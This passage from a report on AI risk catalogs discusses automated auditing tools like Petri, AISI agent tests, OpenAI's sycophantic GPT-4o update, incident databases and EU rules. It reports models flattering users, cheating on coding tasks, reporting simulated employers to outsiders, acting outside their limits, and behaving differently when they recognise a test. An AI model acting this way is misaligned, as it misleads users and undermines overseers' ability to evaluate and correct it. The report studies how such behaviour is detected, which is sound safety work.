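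They also show that open-ended testing can cause harm. Giving agents more access can reveal more, but it also lets them do more damage. AISI is now building tighter network controls and live monitoring, and hopes to keep the tests realistic.

### Automated auditors

Twenty researchers can't spend two weeks with every new model, so laboratories have begun to automate this exploration. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) introduces a free tool that uses three AI models. A researcher writes a seed instruction, which is a short description of a situation to try. An auditor model invents the details, such as a company, its staff and its files, and acts them out in conversation with the target model. A judge model scores the transcript on 36 standard dimensions, including deceiving users and self-preservation, and the researcher reads the transcripts with the most interesting scores.

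Anthropic's first trial tested 14 models with 111 seed instructions. Five models took turns as auditor, which produced 555 conversations for each tested model. People could hardly have run that many by hand.

The seed instructions work as a list, though a looser one than a set of harmful questions. Many describe a specific suspicion, such as that a model will switch off a hospital monitoring system. Anthropic found that current models are not especially good at inventing strategies from scratch, and recommends specific instructions. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 more scenarios. An auditor can depart from its script when the target does something unexpected, but people still choose its starting instructions.

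Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, measured how much Petri's results depend on what the auditor knows. They tested for reward hacking, which here means that a model cheats on a coding task it can't complete. In some runs, they gave the auditor records of the target's behaviour on a related benchmark, together with the benchmark's abstract, a paragraph describing what it tests. The average score rose in all four pairs of models, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1 on a ten-point scale. When they gave the auditor only the abstract, most of the increase remained.

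The auditor apparently needed a better description of the behaviour more than evidence about the target. If so, an automated auditor will do badly with a hazard that nobody has described. The evidence is limited, because most conditions had only 20 runs, the effect disappeared when the researchers framed the behaviour differently, and the resources made no consistent difference for the other two behaviours they tested. The three judge models also agreed only moderately on the scores.

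A judge can flag some unlisted hazards if its scoring includes broad dimensions, such as Petri's standard "needs attention". *AuditBench* (2026), a test of auditing methods, ranks about 318 Petri records per model by how concerning and how bizarre the judge finds them, and keeps the top 50. "Bizarre" is useful here because a judge can apply it without knowing what kind of harm might follow. But it will still miss an unlisted harm that looks ordinary, and the investigators won't see the records below the top 50.

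Automated auditing is better suited to the replication that Shapira and colleagues lacked. In the first trial of Petri, its automated auditing tool, Anthropic saw several models report their simulated employers' wrongdoing to outsiders. The researchers read the records, picked out four factors that might explain the behaviour, and varied them systematically across models. Some models tried to report a company for something explicitly harmless, such as putting sugar in candy. Anthropic had already seen models report wrongdoing in an earlier project, so Petri did not discover the hazard, but it helped the researchers learn that models sometimes react to a story that resembles one about wrongdoing even when nobody is at risk.

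### What OpenAI's testers noticed

Testers may notice something wrong and still not prevent it. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By 28 April, OpenAI was withdrawing the update.

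OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's checks. Standard tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. Some experts who spent time talking to the model reported that it "felt" slightly off, but they were worried about its tone and style, and none of them explicitly named sycophancy.

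OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, although the problem was well known. Staff had been discussing it in connection with GPT-4o for some time, and the company's published guidelines for model behavior discourage it. Outside researchers had also published a test for it, which Slater and colleagues later used in their Petri experiments. A catalog entry would have added little, because the gap was in OpenAI's own release checklist.

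The update also combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together these changes had weakened the main signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

OpenAI went ahead with the release because its measurements looked good, even though a few testers were uneasy. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) called this the biggest mistake. It was an understandable mistake, since a company that postponed every release that seemed odd to someone would release very little. But OpenAI could have asked the testers for examples and checked a larger sample of conversations for the same pattern. It has since added sycophancy tests to its release process, and promises to block a launch over a behaviour problem even when the measurements look good.

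### What testing can't reach

A red team can test only systems that exist. Slater and colleagues tested for resistance to shutdown in a pilot and dropped the test because they saw the behavior so rarely, but a later model might show it often. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models, and admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models improved.

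A model that recognises a test may also behave differently. Anthropic thinks Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this in Petri's more extreme scenarios, and that its scores for behaviour such as self-preservation are therefore slightly too low. Petri 2.0 includes measures to make the scenarios more convincing, and *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) tests others.

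Red teams can also overstate a hazard. When Slater and colleagues gave the auditor a real codebase to draw on, the reward-hacking score fell from 4.8 to 1.3 in one pair of models, and the judges rated the scenario as more realistic. Some of the cheating may have been a response to an artificial situation, although the codebase may also have limited the auditor's choice of strategies. AISI has not determined how far its agents treated the people they deceived as fictional characters.

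Red teams rarely find harms that develop slowly. According to *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), red-teaming exercises end as soon as the model produces harmful content, so they don't measure what people would do with it or whether a web search would have served them as well. Testing an agent for two weeks won't show whether its owner is losing professional skills. OpenAI's testers could have caught the flattery in an afternoon, but they could not have seen whether users came to depend on it.

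Even a behaviour that fits easily into a test may not appear in it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a red team's failure to find a risk does not mean the risk is low. Suppose GPT-5.6 Sol acts outside its limits in one run out of 35 on average, the rate seen in AISI's tests. A tester who ran it 20 times would have a 56% chance of never seeing it do so.

### From a finding to a catalog

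Catalog makers can use only what red teams publish. Feffer and colleagues found that some publish their full instructions, others withhold them to prevent misuse, and others mention red teaming without describing the instructions. OpenAI described its testers' unease about a GPT-4o update only after the update had failed in public.

Nobody appears to have counted how many red-team findings have led to a catalog entry. Shapira and colleagues, AISI and OpenAI all reported cases, but only Shapira's have a documented route into a taxonomy. La Malfa and colleagues built their workplace taxonomy from thousands of generated scenarios and used Shapira's 11 failures as the live-agent cases. Those failures made up only about 0.1% of the material, so they could affect the result only where they matched nothing already there.

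That took six months, from February to August 2026, and it depended on another team choosing to use the study. The MIT editors would probably have to reject *Agents of Chaos* itself, because it is a set of case studies without a general classification of risks. They could accept La Malfa and colleagues' taxonomy if someone recommended it. AISI's incident report and OpenAI's account of GPT-4o would probably be rejected for the same reason as *Agents of Chaos*, though either may reach catalog makers through an incident database.

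Microsoft's red team published its own taxonomy of agent failures in 2025, so the people who saw the failures also sorted them. Few red teams will want to write a taxonomy, but any of them could add a short table to its report. For each odd behaviour, the table would give the conditions in which it occurred, the nearest category in a public catalog, and what that category leaves out. Shapira and colleagues, for instance, could have listed the agent that mistook its own messages for another agent's. The nearest category would be multi-agent risks, which doesn't fit because there was no second agent.

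## When, and on what evidence, should a catalog be updated?

A red team's finding affects an audit only after a catalog editor has acted on it. Editors can revise a catalog on fixed dates, after an incident that fits none of its categories, or when tests show that AI systems have become much more capable.

### Revising on fixed dates

If a catalog is updated on fixed dates, editors don't have to agree that a new risk is important enough to justify a revision, and auditors know when to look for a new version. *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026) summarises a discussion in which a government official described refreshing AI policy roughly every six months. Other participants wanted maps of AI rules to be updated continuously, because the rules can change in a single week.

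Updating a catalog on fixed dates can take work without expanding its categories, as when the nine frameworks in version 4 of the MIT Repository added no subdomain. If a catalog comes out every January, a risk that researchers first describe in February has to wait 11 months, however much specialists discuss it. More frequent versions would shorten that wait but lead to more updates that add no categories.

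### Revising after a jump in capability

The *International AI Safety Report* began as an annual publication, but within nine months its team had decided to publish short "Key Updates" between full editions. In the foreword to the first update, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), its chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wrote that AI was "moving too quickly for a single yearly publication to keep pace" and that significant changes can happen within months or even weeks.

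Bengio, Clare and Prunkl list the measurements behind this decision in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. Clare and Prunkl were the lead writers of the next full edition.

| What the test measures | Around the start of 2025 | Later in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Very difficult questions from over 100 fields (Humanity's Last Exam) | About 5% correct | About 25% |
| Mathematics problems that take experts hours or days (FrontierMath) | About 10% correct | About 25% |
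| Turning known software weaknesses into working attacks at the first attempt | Below 10% success | Almost 30% |
| Length of software tasks that the best systems complete half the time | About 40 minutes | Over two hours |

Only the test of software attacks points to a particular harm. A better score in mathematics shows that something has changed, but not which category an editor should add or revise. Bengio and colleagues had to infer dangers from general abilities, for example that a model that helps researchers fix laboratory procedures might also help someone make a biological weapon. Editors who want to update a catalog when capabilities change should therefore watch tests of abilities that can do damage, and decide in advance what score would prompt a revision. Otherwise they may overlook a gradual rise, because people soon take each new ability for granted, as Bengio and colleagues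 point out.

An editor who watched only for larger training runs could have missed much of the progress of 2025, which came largely without them. EU law uses training size when it presumes that a general-purpose AI model has the high-impact capabilities that count as a systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026).

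If evidence about what models can do is enough to prompt an update, a catalog can be revised before anyone is hurt. AI companies already act on this kind of evidence. In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each released models with extra safeguards against help with weapons, although they could neither prove nor rule out that the models were dangerous.

The drawback is that experts have to agree about harms that haven't happened. The Key Updates are also selective. The first covered only areas where its writers saw especially significant change, so readers can't conclude that a risk it left out had stayed the same. The second covered safeguards and risk management instead. The next full edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, narrowed its scope to "emerging risks". Someone comparing the two annual editions might think experts had stopped worrying about a risk that had merely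 fallen outside the new scope.

### What incident records add

An incident shows that a harm is possible. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) built the taxonomy in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* from incidents, and La Malfa and colleagues later used it as the starting point for their list of workplace risks.

Li and colleagues took reports from the AI Incident Database and a similar public collection, the AIAAIC Repository, and kept the 499 incidents in which a generative AI system was at fault. They left out the OECD's monitor because software compiles it and it defines an incident more broadly. They began with a merged list of harms from two earlier taxonomies, one by Weidinger and colleagues, and added privacy harms from a third. Two researchers practised together on a tenth of the incidents, coded the rest separately and settled their disagreements. For each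 incident, they recorded whom it affected, up to two harms, and every failure that contributed.

The resulting taxonomy has 41 harms in 12 categories, and only one was new. The researchers called it "overburdening ecosystems", meaning that AI-generated material floods a place intended for human work. For example, several magazines closed their online submission forms because poor AI-generated submissions had overwhelmed their editors. Earlier taxonomies had included the gradual loss of human creativity, but not the immediate burden on people who must sort through such material. The bogus bug reports that an expert mentioned in the survey by Saeri and colleagues are the same kind of harm, which Li and colleagues had described several months before that survey began.

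The researchers read 499 cases by hand and found only one new harm. That may mean earlier writers had anticipated nearly everything in the two databases. But the researchers started from those writers' lists, and a coder working from a list can usually fit a case into one of its categories.

The records were more useful for showing how often harms occur and why. Malicious use, such as fraud or fake pornography, contributed to 198 incidents, and false statements by a model contributed to 56. Most incidents harmed people who weren't using the system, but Velázquez and colleagues had earlier studied 639 incidents and found that the vast majority harmed the person using it. Li and colleagues suggest that generative AI differs from older AI in whom it harms. The method may also explain part of the difference, because Velázquez and colleagues had language models classify the incidents.

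*When AI Fails, What Works?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) uses incident records to extend a different MIT catalog, which lists mitigations (ways of reducing AI risks). The MIT team had compiled it from 831 measures in 13 published frameworks and sorted them into four categories and 23 subcategories.

Popchanovska and colleagues gathered 9,705 news articles about AI incidents from three databases. A language model, GPT-5-mini, extracted what companies, courts and officials had done in response, and found such actions in 6,893 articles. The model then drafted groups of similar responses. The researchers compared the groups with the MIT list by hand, and made four new categories from those that didn't match:

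- Corrective and restrictive actions, such as withdrawing a product or pausing its use in one country.
- Legal, regulatory and enforcement actions, such as lawsuits and fines.
- Financial, economic and market controls, such as compensation or a ban on buying a product.
- Avoidance and denial, in which a company rejects responsibility.

These contain seven subcategories. The researchers added two more, on investigating incidents and on training and supporting people, to existing MIT categories.

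When the model sorted the responses into the enlarged list, 9,629 of its 23,994 labels, or 40%, went to the new subcategories. The paper reports a 67% expansion because it divides the new labels by the 14,365 old ones. Both figures are uncertain. Each article counts separately, so a widely reported incident may count many times. Withdrawing a faulty product could also fit under "incident response", which the MIT list already had, and denying responsibility doesn't reduce any risk to the public. Still, the original list had no category for a court order or a fine, and an auditor who used it to check plans for handling accidents would not have asked about compensation for victims.

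Because incident records contain only harms that somebody noticed and reported, they give a distorted picture of how common each harm is:

recorded cases = cases that occurred × share noticed × share of those reported

Suppose criminals commit 100 frauds with faked voices, victims notice 90% of them, and journalists report half of those. The database then contains 45 frauds. Suppose also that employees secretly let a chatbot do work that needed their own judgement in 1,000 cases, colleagues notice 20% of them, and 5% of those get reported. The database then contains 10 of these cases. Fraud looks 4.5 times as common as secret chatbot use, although it is actually a tenth as common.

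These numbers are invented, but Li and colleagues expect this kind of bias. They think databases may overrepresent sensational harms and underrepresent secret use at work. Companies also have little incentive to report faults they find during development and testing. The databases define an incident as a single event, which is another reason slow harms rarely appear in them.

Li and colleagues also left out of their published taxonomy any harm on their starting list that did not appear in an incident. That is reasonable for a study of existing harms, but an editor who replaced an older catalog with theirs would delete risks that people had anticipated. Incident records are a good reason to add categories but not to remove them.

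### Rules about unlisted risks

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the European Commission to consider once a year whether to amend its lists of banned practices and high-risk uses of AI. The Commission can add a high-risk use by itself, but only within the eight areas the Act already names, such as education and employment, and only if the use is at least as risky as those on the list. Adding a new area requires new legislation, and the Commission has to consider whether one is needed only by August 2028 and every four years after that, so the least familiar uses are reviewed least often.

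Companies that sell high-risk systems have a broader duty, because Article 9 requires them to identify all known and foreseeable risks. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026) lists the sources of risk that the Act names, and warns that the list is therefore a minimum. A company can still argue afterwards that nobody could have foreseen a new risk. The EU has postponed these duties, so Article 9 has seen little use.

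The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has a more detailed procedure for the companies that build the most powerful models. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), the code is voluntary, but regulators presume that a company following it complies with the corresponding parts of the Act. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) lists the four risks that a company following the code must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

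The company must then look for other risks. It lists possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It has to consider what it knows about its model and similar ones, including serious incidents and near misses, and relevant information from the EU's AI Office and scientific panel. It examines the nature and causes of each risk and decides which ones are systemic. Collusion between AI systems is one of the causes the code tells companies to consider, so a company following the code would have had a reason to think about cooperating agents a year before the attack on Hugging Face.

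The weakness is that the company itself decides whether a further risk is systemic. It could put its effort into the four named risks and treat the rest as a formality. That would leave out a lot, since fundamental rights barely appear in the four, apart from a little under manipulation.

The code also combines all three reasons for a revision. A company must reassess its safety framework at least every 12 months, and sooner if it has good reason to think the framework is no longer adequate, for instance because of a serious incident or a material change in a model's abilities. Catalog editors could do the same, revising a catalog at least once a year and sooner if there is evidence that it is no longer adequate.

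#### The EU's scientific panel

The AI Act also created a panel of independent experts who can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if they suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk. The alert lets the Commission demand information, test the model and request safety measures, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

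The experts can raise an alert about a risk before it appears on a list, but a simple majority must approve it. If all 60 members vote, one member who has noticed an early sign would have to persuade 30 others. Only 20 members, a third of the panel, are needed to ask the Commission to request information from a company, which may be a more realistic way to follow up a weak signal. An alert is about a particular model, so it wouldn't add a category to any catalog, though an editor could treat it as a reason to consider adding one.

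Bertuzzi (2025) reported in July that the Commission would rely on the panel's alerts from August, during the year before it gained its full powers to investigate. But the Commission did not announce the panel's members until 1 June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026), so for ten of those 12 months there was nobody to issue an alert.

On 9 October 2026, the panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents, how well people can monitor models, and recursive self-improvement. It met again on 23 November, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The Commission's page about the panel, last updated on 5 November, mentions the October meeting but no alert. An alert could exist without the public knowing, because members sign a declaration of confidentiality.

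In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called incidents at AI laboratories the first enforcement test of the EU's AI rules. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* reports that the EU has sent companies more than 30 requests for information and the AI Office has about 125 staff. A Commission spokesman declined to detail what the companies had told regulators, so outsiders can't tell whether any request concerned a risk missing from existing catalogs.

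Four members of the European Parliament say that current rules do not apply to research, testing or development, but the Commission replies that it can enforce the EU AI Act from the testing phase onwards if a company loses control of a model in a way that affects the EU's internal market. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face attack was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. If companies don't have to report such incidents, catalog editors may never hear of them.

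#### NIST's wording

In the United States, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023 calls on organisations to have people and methods in place to regularly identify and track "existing, unanticipated, and emergent AI risks". It also calls for procedures to respond to a previously unknown risk once someone finds it.

NIST's wording is broader than the EU's "foreseeable", because it includes risks that nobody predicted. But NIST's framework is voluntary and leaves each organisation to decide where to look, whereas the EU code gives companies particular sources to check. NIST's framework also doesn't require organisations to publish what they find, so there is no public record of how many unanticipated risks companies have discovered by following it.

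### New categories and old scores

When an editor adds a category, an auditor can no longer compare the new results with the old ones without some extra work. Suppose that 24 categories have an average coverage of 40%, and that the editor adds one with 5% coverage. The average falls to

(24 × 40 + 5) ÷ 25 = 38.6%

A reader might conclude that protection had weakened, although no law had changed. The auditor can prevent this misreading by reporting the old 24 categories separately.

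Dividing a category does more to disrupt comparisons with earlier audits. In the earlier example of ten documents, hacking and biological weapons shared a category with 90% coverage. If the editor separates them, the auditor reports 80% and 10%, and neither figure can be compared directly with the old 90%.

Rescoring the old documents solves both problems. Adding one category to an audit of 1,000 documents takes 1,000 new scores, about 4% of the 24,000 that the whole table needs. This takes little work when a language model does the scoring, and it is possible because AGORA keeps laws and bills after they lapse. However, the auditor needs the same model and instructions as before. If the developer has withdrawn the model, the auditor has to rescore everything with another one to distinguish changes in the law from differences between the models.

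An auditor who can't rescore every document can score a sample under both the old and new lists, as health statisticians do when they revise the classification of causes of death. Suppose 60 of 200 sampled documents cover a category under its old definition and 45 do under the new one. The ratio is 45 ÷ 60, or 0.75, so 32% coverage in an older audit corresponds to about 24% under the new definition. This estimate assumes that the ratio holds for documents outside the sample, which is less likely if lawmakers' vocabulary has changed since the older audit.

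Editors could also mark a new category as provisional. Auditors would score documents on it at once but leave it out of averages and trends until the next scheduled version. A risk would need less evidence to enter the catalog, because a mistaken entry would only add a little scoring and reading. A single well-documented incident could be enough, or a measured ability with a plausible account of how it could cause harm. Before making the category permanent, editors could ask for more evidence, such as a second incident or a demonstration that a rule written without the category would fail.

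### What auditors could report about their limits

An auditor could publish a few facts that let readers judge how likely the catalog is to be out of date. For the April 2026 audit by the MIT team and CSET, those facts would be roughly as follows.

| Fact | April 2026 audit |
|---|---|
| Catalog | MIT Repository; 24 subdomains, unchanged since April 2025 |
| Newest version of the catalog at the time | Version 4, 4 December 2025 |
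| Last database search for new frameworks | 4 April 2024 |
| Date of the documents | 23 March 2026 |
| Risks in the documents that fitted no category | Apparently not recorded |
| Sources searched for risks outside the catalog | Apparently none |

The version matters because people often describe a catalog by its size, and sizes go out of date. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's announcement of version 4 gives the total as over 1,700 risks in one place and over 1,600 risks from 65 frameworks, the figures for version 3, in another. Popchanovska and colleagues also give the older total. NIST sets a good example for catalog makers by numbering the versions of its framework and promising a table with the date and description of every change.

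The auditor would also ask the scorer whether each document addresses any harm that none of the categories covers, and report the share of mentions that could not be placed. If the scorer found 3,000 mentions of risks and could not place 60 of them, the share would be 2%. A low share could mean only that the categories are very broad, as it did when workers tested the MIT taxonomy for La Malfa and colleagues. So the auditor should also report how much of the material went into the largest category. The unplaced mentions should be printed in full, since a reader may see a pattern that the auditor missed.

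Several researchers already publish some of this information. The MIT team gives the date of its documents. Slattery and colleagues describe their search and report that 13% of their entries matched no subdomain. Li and colleagues name the databases they used, explain why they left one out, and publish their coded incidents. These last two teams, however, were building catalogs rather than auditing documents. Among studies that score documents, Jaworski and Sutton's work on annual reports comes closest, because they tested their list for omissions and named the categories the test could not confirm. No coverage audit appears to report all three items, namely the catalog's version, the share of material that fitted nowhere, and the sources searched for new risks.

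An auditor who finds risks that don't fit the catalog could also send them to its editors, though for the MIT Repository the auditor would probably have to organize them into a general classification first.
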